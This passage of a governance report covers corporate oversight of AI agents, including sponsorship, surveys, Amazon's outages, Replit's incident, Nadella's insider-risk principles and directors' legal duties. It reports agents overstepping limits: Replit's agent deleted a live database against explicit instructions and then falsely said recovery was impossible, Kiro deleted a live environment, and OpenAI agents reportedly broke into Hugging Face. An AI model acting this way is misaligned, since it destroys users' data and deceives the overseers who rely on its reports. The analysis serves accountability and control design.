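Other Entra defaults can make sponsorship nominal. If a person creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, that person usually becomes the sponsor automatically. An agent can also have up to 100 sponsors, including as many as five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's rights. With responsibility spread that widely, it may be that nobody acts as the sponsor in practice.

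It isn't clear how often an agent's owner changes. Matt Fangman of SailPoint, which sells identity software, writes in The Hacker News that ownership typically changes four times in an agent's first year. He gives no data, and the four owners he lists, from the executive sponsor to the security teams, would mean only three changes. Still, the order he describes is plausible and worrying, because the executive who set the goals has moved on by the time the agent is running.

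### Remedies

The most useful remedy is a CISO who can veto an agent's access to security tooling and doesn't report to the agent's sponsor. The sponsor should be able to appeal, because CISOs have their own bias towards refusing. They take the blame for incidents and get little credit for the work an agent saves. A company could require the CISO to give written reasons for a veto within five working days and let the sponsor appeal to the chief executive, or to a board committee if the chief executive is the sponsor. The agent keeps its existing permissions until someone decides.

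Executives' agents should follow the same rules as everyone else's. In its August guidance for directors, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls for minimum access for staff and services, "including AI agents", and makes no exception for rank. Fixed technical limits work better than relying on employees to stand up to executives. If the firewall system blocks all changes from personal AI assistants, no junior engineer has to refuse the chief executive. If a person must review a request from an executive's agent, the reviewer should work outside that executive's chain of command.

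Some exceptions to the rules are unavoidable, for instance when an outage locks out the usual administrators. The company can give each exception an expiry date and report the total to the board. A rise in exceptions for senior staff would be an early sign that they are not held to the same rules as everyone else.

Cutting a sponsor's bonus after each incident would discourage sponsors from reporting incidents. It is safer to tie the bonus to things an auditor can test, such as how quickly the sponsor's team can stop an agent in a drill, or what share of the team's agents have had their permissions reviewed this quarter. Sponsors can game these measures too, but they would still have to run some drills and reviews to do so.

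Microsoft offers automatic emails that tell a sponsor's manager and co-sponsors when the sponsor changes jobs. An email can go unread, so the new sponsor should have to confirm that they accept the agent and its current access. If nobody confirms within two weeks, the company could reduce the agent to read-only access, which would probably prompt the team using it to find a new sponsor.

### What executives believe and what staff report

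Several vendors have compared executives' confidence with what happens lower down. The headline gaps are large, but the groups often answered different questions.

| Survey | Executives | Comparison group | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, on visibility | 90% confident in their visibility into AI tools | 52% of workers have used an AI tool without approval | No |
| Okta, on policy | 65% call AI policies very clear | 43% of workers agree | Yes |
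| Gravitee | 82% confident that policies prevent unauthorised agent actions | About 14% full security approval, according to technical teams | No |
| Darktrace | 18% report high AI autonomy in security operations | 14% of all respondents | Yes |

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports a research firm's survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries, conducted in March 2026. Okta sells identity software and paid for the survey. It treats the 52% of workers who said they had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval as evidence that executives' confidence is misplaced. But a single use was enough to count, and a company can see a tool that it hasn't approved. All the workers had also used AI within the previous three months, so the figure would probably be lower for staff in general. Okta doesn't report that the executives and workers came from the same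 companies.

The difference over policies is better evidence, because both groups judged how clear and accessible their employer's rules were. It suggests that executives overestimate how well staff understand those rules, but it has little bearing on whether an agent can change a firewall.

Okta's results also vary by country. In the United States, 67% of workers had used unapproved AI, compared with 31% in France. Fewer than 80 executives and workers in the sample, about 10% of the total, were French, so the national figures are imprecise.

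Okta also surveyed more than 300 CISOs and other security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could reach or what they were authorised to do. That is far below 90%, though knowing all this about agents is harder than having visibility into AI tools. The two reports also seem inconsistent. One criticises companies for applying human identity policies to agents, while the other treats it as a weakness that only 34% of executives say they always apply the same controls to humans and agents.

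The Gravitee figures come from 919 executives and technical staff. Thesythesis.ai's *The Confidence Gap* says the technical teams reported how many of their agents had full approval from security and IT. SiliconANGLE instead describes the result as the 14.4% of organisations that had approved *every* agent. A company that had approved 95 of its 100 agents would be excluded from SiliconANGLE's 14.4% but would score 95% on the other measure. Neither version directly contradicts executives' confidence in their policies.

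Darktrace, a security vendor, asked all its respondents the same question and found a much smaller gap. The Cloud Security Alliance reports more than 1,500 respondents for what appears to be the same survey. If 300 of them were executives, the margin of error on the 18% would be about four percentage points, as large as the gap. Overall, 70% of respondents said that AI in their security operations could act only with human approval.

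Confidence can also exceed practice within a single group, so executives' distance from the work isn't the only problem. Cequence Security (another vendor) and a research firm surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 33% of organisations gave agents least-privilege access, even though the leaders were confident in their access controls.

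### Whether sponsorship makes agents safer

None of these surveys tested sponsorship, but there is some evidence that senior backing goes with better financial results. In its 2025 survey on the state of AI, McKinsey found that a chief executive's oversight of AI governance was among the factors most closely linked to higher reported profits from generative AI. This doesn't show that oversight caused the profits, because chief executives may take charge of projects that already look promising. Profits also don't measure security, since a profitable agent can have far too much access.

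No published study appears to have compared how often agents cause security incidents at companies with and without a strong sponsor. A simple comparison could easily mislead, because banks may have both more sponsors and stricter controls since regulators demand them, and a company may appoint a sponsor because it has just had an incident.

Better detection could make sponsorship look harmful to someone who reads only the incident reports. Suppose a strong sponsor halves a company's agent incidents, from 20 a year to 10, and pays for logging that raises the share the company notices from 30% to 80%. The company would then report eight incidents a year instead of six.

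A large company could test more fairly whether sponsors make a difference by appointing them in half its divisions, chosen at random, and in the other half a year later. During that year, testers would have agents in every division request the same harmless but forbidden changes, such as switching off logging on a spare server. The company would count how many requests succeeded and measure how long each division took to notice. Because the testers would know about every attempt, better logging could not inflate the number of successes.

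## How executives and boards have responded to incidents

No company is known to have run a test like that, so most of the evidence about executives comes from what they did after an incident. Amazon's case is the most detailed, because journalists obtained internal documents and the company published two rebuttals within three weeks.

### Amazon's outage of December 2025

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they spend. In mid-December 2025, the tool was interrupted for 13 hours in part of mainland China. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

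Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. They also said the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person. A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon said the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to its live production systems.

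Both sides agree that the access controls failed and disagree mainly about what to call the failure. Kiro was able to delete the environment because it had excess permissions, but that doesn't explain why it did so. As Amazon says, an engineer could have typed the same command, but an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live service to repair it.

Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Either the engineer approved the deletion, perhaps without understanding the request, or someone had set Kiro to act without asking. Amazon hasn't said which happened, and the two failures need different fixes. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

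The peer-review rule might have prevented the outage, since a second engineer could have questioned the deletion. But The Stack pointed out that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Review also leaves an overly broad role in place. If excess permissions were the cause, removing them would be the more direct fix. Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards", but it has named only peer review and staff training.

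The two sides also disagreed about the earlier outage, which three employees linked to another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is about which part of the company it affected. AWS's statement to The Decoder said the new safeguards followed "these events", though the plural may just be loose wording.

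### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. NDTV summarised internal documents that Business Insider had obtained about two of them. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March it lost 6.3 million orders in an outage that lasted nearly six hours.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's site, called engineers to a meeting on 10 March. The briefing note, which the Financial Times quoted in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. According to the newspaper, the note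 also said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

Someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, says the Financial Times saw both versions. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites CNBC's report of the edit. Neither article explains who made the change or why. It could have been made to hide an embarrassing cause, or to correct the document after someone checked the incidents.

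In its second rebuttal, published on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, that none had involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. The documents support some claims on each side.

| Disputed point | Amazon's position | What the reported documents support |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributed to a run of incidents | Only one recent incident involved AI tools | The first version of the note named AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025 |
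| AI-written code caused the outages | It caused none of them | Nothing reported contradicts Amazon, since an "AI-assisted" change can also mean that a person followed an AI tool's advice |
| Senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior staff | They don't have to | The Financial Times reports that the note contained this rule |
| Amazon added approvals | It added none specifically for engineers working with AI tools | Changes to about 335 critical systems needed two reviewers for 90 days, whether or not AI was involved |

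Much of the disagreement arises because Amazon's "only one" covers outages in a single week, while the note describes a trend over several months. Amazon denied adding approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, but the 90-day rules applied to everyone working on those systems. Treadwell called these rules "controlled friction" in an internal document.

Reports about the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, published by Canadian Occupational Safety, gives a narrower denial, that they don't need it for *every* such change. Perhaps Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon adopted the broader 90-day reset instead, but no published document confirms this.

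Amazon's account of the one AI-related incident is also hard to reconcile with its claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI". An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool contributed to the incident, as did the outdated page and the engineer's trust in the tool. In Meta's incident the same month, an employee similarly acted on an agent's bad advice.

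The larger outage had no reported link to AI. According to the documents, someone deployed a change on 5 March without the formal documentation and approval process, and Amazon lost about 50 times as many orders as on 2 March. This supports Amazon's decision to require two reviewers for all changes to critical systems, because a rule for AI-assisted changes alone would not have covered the 5 March change.

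Journalists described and quoted the documents but didn't publish them in full, so outsiders can't check them. Some later accounts don't mention the dispute. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, presents inadequate review of AI-generated code as the established cause.

### The target for using AI tools

While these incidents were happening, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked adoption closely, according to employees who spoke to the Financial Times. Developers could meet the target without giving an agent access to live systems, for example by asking an assistant one coding question a week.

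But pressure to use the tools could discourage careful review. One employee described "so much pressure", and several worried that managers watched usage figures, even though Amazon said these wouldn't count in performance reviews (Fortune, 2026). Some staff ran up their usage for its own sake, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing", after the units of text that AI models process. One engineer told Nolan that colleagues were relying more on AI and that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

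Amazon shut down KiroRank, an internal leaderboard that ranked staff by AI use, on 29 May. Treadwell told employees not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI", the Miami Herald reports. Amazon said the leaderboard had never been a formal or approved tool. The company now also counts "normalised deployments", which measure how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. In November it revised its guidelines for software engineers to put customer results ahead of the amount of AI they use, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*.

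These changes responded mainly to wasted computing and people gaming the figures. No published evidence shows that the target caused an outage. The new measure is better because it counts code that reaches users. Amazon could improve it further by subtracting code changes it later had to reverse, since a change can ship successfully and then take down the checkout page.

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that Amazon has put more effort into defending the reputation of AI than that of its engineers. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, says AWS usually handles ordinary outages well, with a short notice and sometimes a review, and can't recall it publishing a rebuttal over one. Amazon could have settled much of the argument by publishing its internal review of the December outage with the sensitive details removed, though it is entitled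 to correct mistakes in the press and says the Financial Times corrected some of its claims.

### Replit's change to its product

Replit, a company whose agent builds software from plain-English instructions, responded differently to an incident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was using the agent to build an application and had repeatedly told it to make no changes. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

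Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He promised to separate development databases from those used by live applications, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. He also offered Lemkin a refund.

Separating development databases from live ones matters most because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Lemkin told the agent in writing to change nothing, but it had enough access to make changes anyway. If an agent can reach only a development database, its mistakes there don't affect customers' data. Customers can test the separation by asking the agent to delete a harmless record from a live application.

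Replit could not dispute what happened as easily as Amazon could, because Lemkin had posted the agent's messages publicly as he worked. Amazon employed the engineers and owned both the agent and the records. Replit also had a commercial reason to act quickly, since other customers could lose their data in the same way.

Anthropic's Claude Code deleted engineer Alexey Grigorev's website while he was updating it. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". By letting it make and carry out the changes by itself, he had removed checks that should have stopped the deletion. He recovered his data with help from AWS, according to Nolan. Like Amazon, Grigorev blamed the user, but his explanation is more convincing because he was describing his own mistake and had no AI product to defend.

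### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has made the broadest proposal. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), published in October, he argues that companies should manage AI models much as they manage powerful employees, because a model with access to important systems, like a person, can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. He also argues that a company using a model remains responsible whatever assurances the provider gives.

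In an essay, Nadella calls for the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model. He says no model should check its own work, and every meaningful action should leave a record that the model can't alter. He also wants an authorised person to always be able to stop a model partway through a task, which he compares to an emergency brake. When a failure occurs, he wants the people affected to be told promptly, including which controls failed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that the essay drew responses from Elon Musk and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman.

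Most of these principles could have helped in Amazon's December outage. External controls could have kept Kiro out of the live environment, and a tamper-proof record would have shown whether the engineer approved the deletion. The emergency brake might have helped less, because someone would have had to notice the destructive command before it finished.

Agents are only partly comparable to employees. A company can interview a new employee, who usually has a career to protect and so has a reason for caution that an agent lacks. A flaw in a model can also appear in every agent that runs on it, whereas one employee's bad habit affects only that person's work. Companies would therefore need to give agents less access than trusted employees in similar jobs, and to watch for the same mistake in many places at once.

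Nadella's essay doesn't describe an incident at Microsoft, so it is more a proposal to other companies than a response to a failure of his own. Microsoft also sells several of the controls he recommends, including separate identities for agents. Neely (2026) reports in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that Nadella repeated the argument at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November. The most useful test of his disclosure principle will be what Microsoft publishes when one of its own agents fails.

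### AWS looks for an alternative to human approval

Matt Garman, the head of AWS, has emphasized adoption more. Moore (2026) reports in *'Get the foundation right'* that in November Garman said AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI. He and Nadella may disagree less than this suggests, because Nadella's brake is one of seven principles and he wants limits in place before anyone has to use it.

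Amazon has also become more doubtful about the kind of safeguard it added after the December outage. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that the company's top security engineer argued in June that human approval of AI actions breaks down because people are inconsistent. This doesn't necessarily contradict the peer-review rule, since each reviewer may get only a few requests a week.

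On 1 December AWS announced Greenlight, a service meant to reduce the need for human approval. Customers define rules for an agent, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agent can't break them. AWS says a company will need to test each rule only once (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). The product is still in preview.

A proof of this kind would be stronger than a sample of tests, which can miss an unusual case, but it can only show that the agent obeys the rules someone has written. In December, a rule such as "never delete a live environment" could have blocked Kiro, but "stay within the permissions of this role" would have allowed the deletion because the role was too broad. A company would also need to recheck its rules whenever its systems changed.

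Kiro's own team has described a more modest arrangement, in which an agent investigates faults in the service that runs Kiro. Of the agent's actions, 96.9% only read information, and Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, says the team can require approval for the rest. In one case the agent produced a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm at 2:33 a.m., and an engineer decided what to do. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is sensible to have the agent do the slow searching and a person make the decision that could cause harm.

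### Which responses outsiders can check

Executives' responses fall into six types, and most leave little evidence that customers or investors could use to check whether anything changed.

| Response | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Disputing the cause | Amazon, twice | The statements, but not the internal reviews behind them |
| Adding approvals | Amazon's peer review and 90-day reset | Very little without leaked documents or an audit |
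| Cutting permissions | No clear example after an incident | An auditor could compare roles before and after |
| Changing products | Replit's separate databases | Customers can test the change |
| Pausing use | OpenAI's two-day halt to testing in July 2026 | Mostly the company's own account |
| Replacing people | No known case | Departures of senior executives usually become public |

The gap in the third row is surprising, since excess permissions appear in so many explanations of agent incidents. Companies may well have cut permissions without announcing it. They may also find it easier to add approvals, because nobody loses access they already had.

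An internal change can be at least as safe as a product change. Amazon's two-reviewer rule may have prevented more harm than any feature Replit added, because it covered systems handling millions of orders. Customers can't find out whether Amazon's reviewers read what they approve, but an outside auditor could by checking a sample of changes against the approval records and asking an engineer to attempt a forbidden change without review.

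A pause is hard to interpret, and its length matters less than what the company has to prove before ending it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a few days after OpenAI's pause ended.

The absence of dismissals could mean that companies treat agent incidents as failures of systems, which encourages staff to report them. It could equally mean that no executive considers such a failure their own responsibility.

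### What the law expects of directors

Directors are supposed to know whether the company can control its most serious risks, even though they don't run its agents themselves. Many large US companies, including Amazon, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts set the best-known standard for this duty. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, directors can be liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings.

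Shareholder claims that directors failed in their oversight are hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Bad faith here means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Delaware also lets companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do so.

Two Delaware cases show roughly when a lawsuit against directors for poor oversight can proceed. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit against its directors continue because the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. SolarWinds, a software company, suffered one of the largest known cyberattacks in 2020. A Delaware judge dismissed a similar lawsuit against its directors in 2022 because the board had assigned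 cybersecurity to committees, and the committees' poor reporting did not amount to bad faith.

The judge in the SolarWinds case also doubted whether the duty covers business risks when the company itself has broken no law. That matters for agents because many of their mistakes are expensive but legal. Suppose a retailer's directors are told three times in six months that an agent switched off logging on payment servers, and they never ask what management is doing about it. That would look like ignoring warnings, but the claim would be much stronger against the directors of a bank that a regulator requires to keep those logs.

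Executive sponsors may owe a similar duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that corporate officers must also watch for serious problems within their own areas and report them upwards. Not every sponsor is legally an officer, but one who is and who hides repeated agent incidents from the board could face a claim that the directors would not face.

No Delaware court appears to have decided an oversight claim about a company's own AI agent.

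### What companies tell investors about their boards

US-listed companies must describe each year how the board oversees cybersecurity risks, including which committee, if any, is responsible and how it learns about them. They must also describe management's role and the relevant expertise of the managers in charge. The SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose which directors had cyber expertise, but dropped this from the final rule in 2023.

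Investors can learn from the annual disclosure who is responsible for oversight, but not what those people found. A company doesn't have to report how many agents can change its security settings, how often the committee discussed them or whether the committee ever refused a request from management. A company whose board reviews every serious agent incident could therefore publish almost the same paragraph as one whose board has never heard of any.

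Voluntary disclosures about AI have grown quickly. The accounting and consulting firm EY reviewed 2025 filings from 80 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. The Conference Board, a business research group, looked at the wider S&P 500.

| Disclosure | 2025 | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of risk includes AI (EY) | 48% | 16% in 2024 |
| At least one board committee oversees AI (EY) | 40% | 11% in 2024 |
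| A director's qualifications mention AI (EY) | 44% | 26% in 2024 |
| Company reports a material AI risk (Conference Board) | 72% | 12% in 2023 |

Some of this growth probably comes from changes in what companies disclose, since a board may have discussed AI for years before the company mentioned it in a filing. "AI experience" can mean anything from building models to sitting on the board of a company that uses them. The AI risks in these filings include damage to reputation, copyright claims and new regulation, so a company can disclose a material AI risk without mentioning agents.

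Shareholders have occasionally asked companies for more oversight and disclosure on AI. In 2024, about 10% of votes at Amazon supported a proposal for a new board committee on AI and human rights, while about 37% at Apple supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI. Neither proposal concerned agents with access to security systems. The votes suggest that investors are more willing to ask for information than to tell a board how to organise itself.

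### Advice to boards

The Australian Signals Directorate accepts short outages from rapid patching in its July 2026 guide, and its August guidance covers minimum access for AI agents. Directors who follow this advice have to apply both. Management could cite the July guide to argue for letting an agent patch servers without waiting for approval. The board could accept the occasional outage and still refuse to let the same agent edit firewall rules or delete logs. It should ask to see the agent's actual permissions before agreeing.

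The advice isn't binding, but Australian law requires directors to act with reasonable care and diligence, and a court could use official guidance as evidence of what a careful director would have known. The guidance is much weaker evidence of what boards do, because neither document shows that any board has changed an agent's permissions. Nor do the many guides that law firms and consultants have written for directors.

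### Insurers' terms

Insurers may influence boards more than guidance does, because directors rely on insurance to pay for lawsuits. Delaware law generally doesn't let a company reimburse its directors for what they pay to settle claims brought on the company's behalf. Oversight claims are usually brought this way, so directors may have to pay settlements themselves if their insurance doesn't.

Some insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for policies that include directors' and officers' cover. Other insurers sell policies specifically for losses caused by AI.

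It isn't clear how many companies have accepted AI exclusions in their insurance policies. Insurers may not use the available wording in most policies, and large companies can often negotiate its removal. A board can check its cover by asking its broker about a specific case, such as an agent with valid permissions that disables logging and lets an intruder go unnoticed. A cyber policy might cover the intrusion, while an AI exclusion in another policy removes cover for the lawsuit against the directors.

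### Whether any board has acted

As of early December 2026, no board is publicly known to have dismissed an executive, cut anyone's pay or ordered its own investigation because of an incident caused by the company's AI agent. Neither of Amazon's rebuttals mentions its board.

After other security failures, executives have left or had their bonuses cut. The chief executive of Equifax, a credit agency, left within three weeks of the company disclosing a huge data breach in 2017. In 2024 Microsoft's board cut the cash bonus of its chief executive, Satya Nadella, from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million, at his own request, after serious security lapses. Qantas, the Australian airline, reduced its executives' bonuses in 2025 after criminals stole data on 5.7 million customers.

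The difference may simply be the amount of harm. Most boards probably wouldn't hear about a 13-hour interruption to a cost-reporting tool in one region. They probably would hear about the loss of 6.3 million orders, but the reported documents don't attribute that outage to AI. An agent that exposed millions of customers' records would probably put executives under the same pressure as any other breach of that size.

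Boards may also have acted in private. They rarely publish their minutes, and a committee that told management to withdraw an agent's access would have no general duty to announce it. In Delaware, shareholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can demand certain board records. If an agent causes a large enough loss, those records may be outsiders' first reliable account of what directors knew about the agent's permissions and when.
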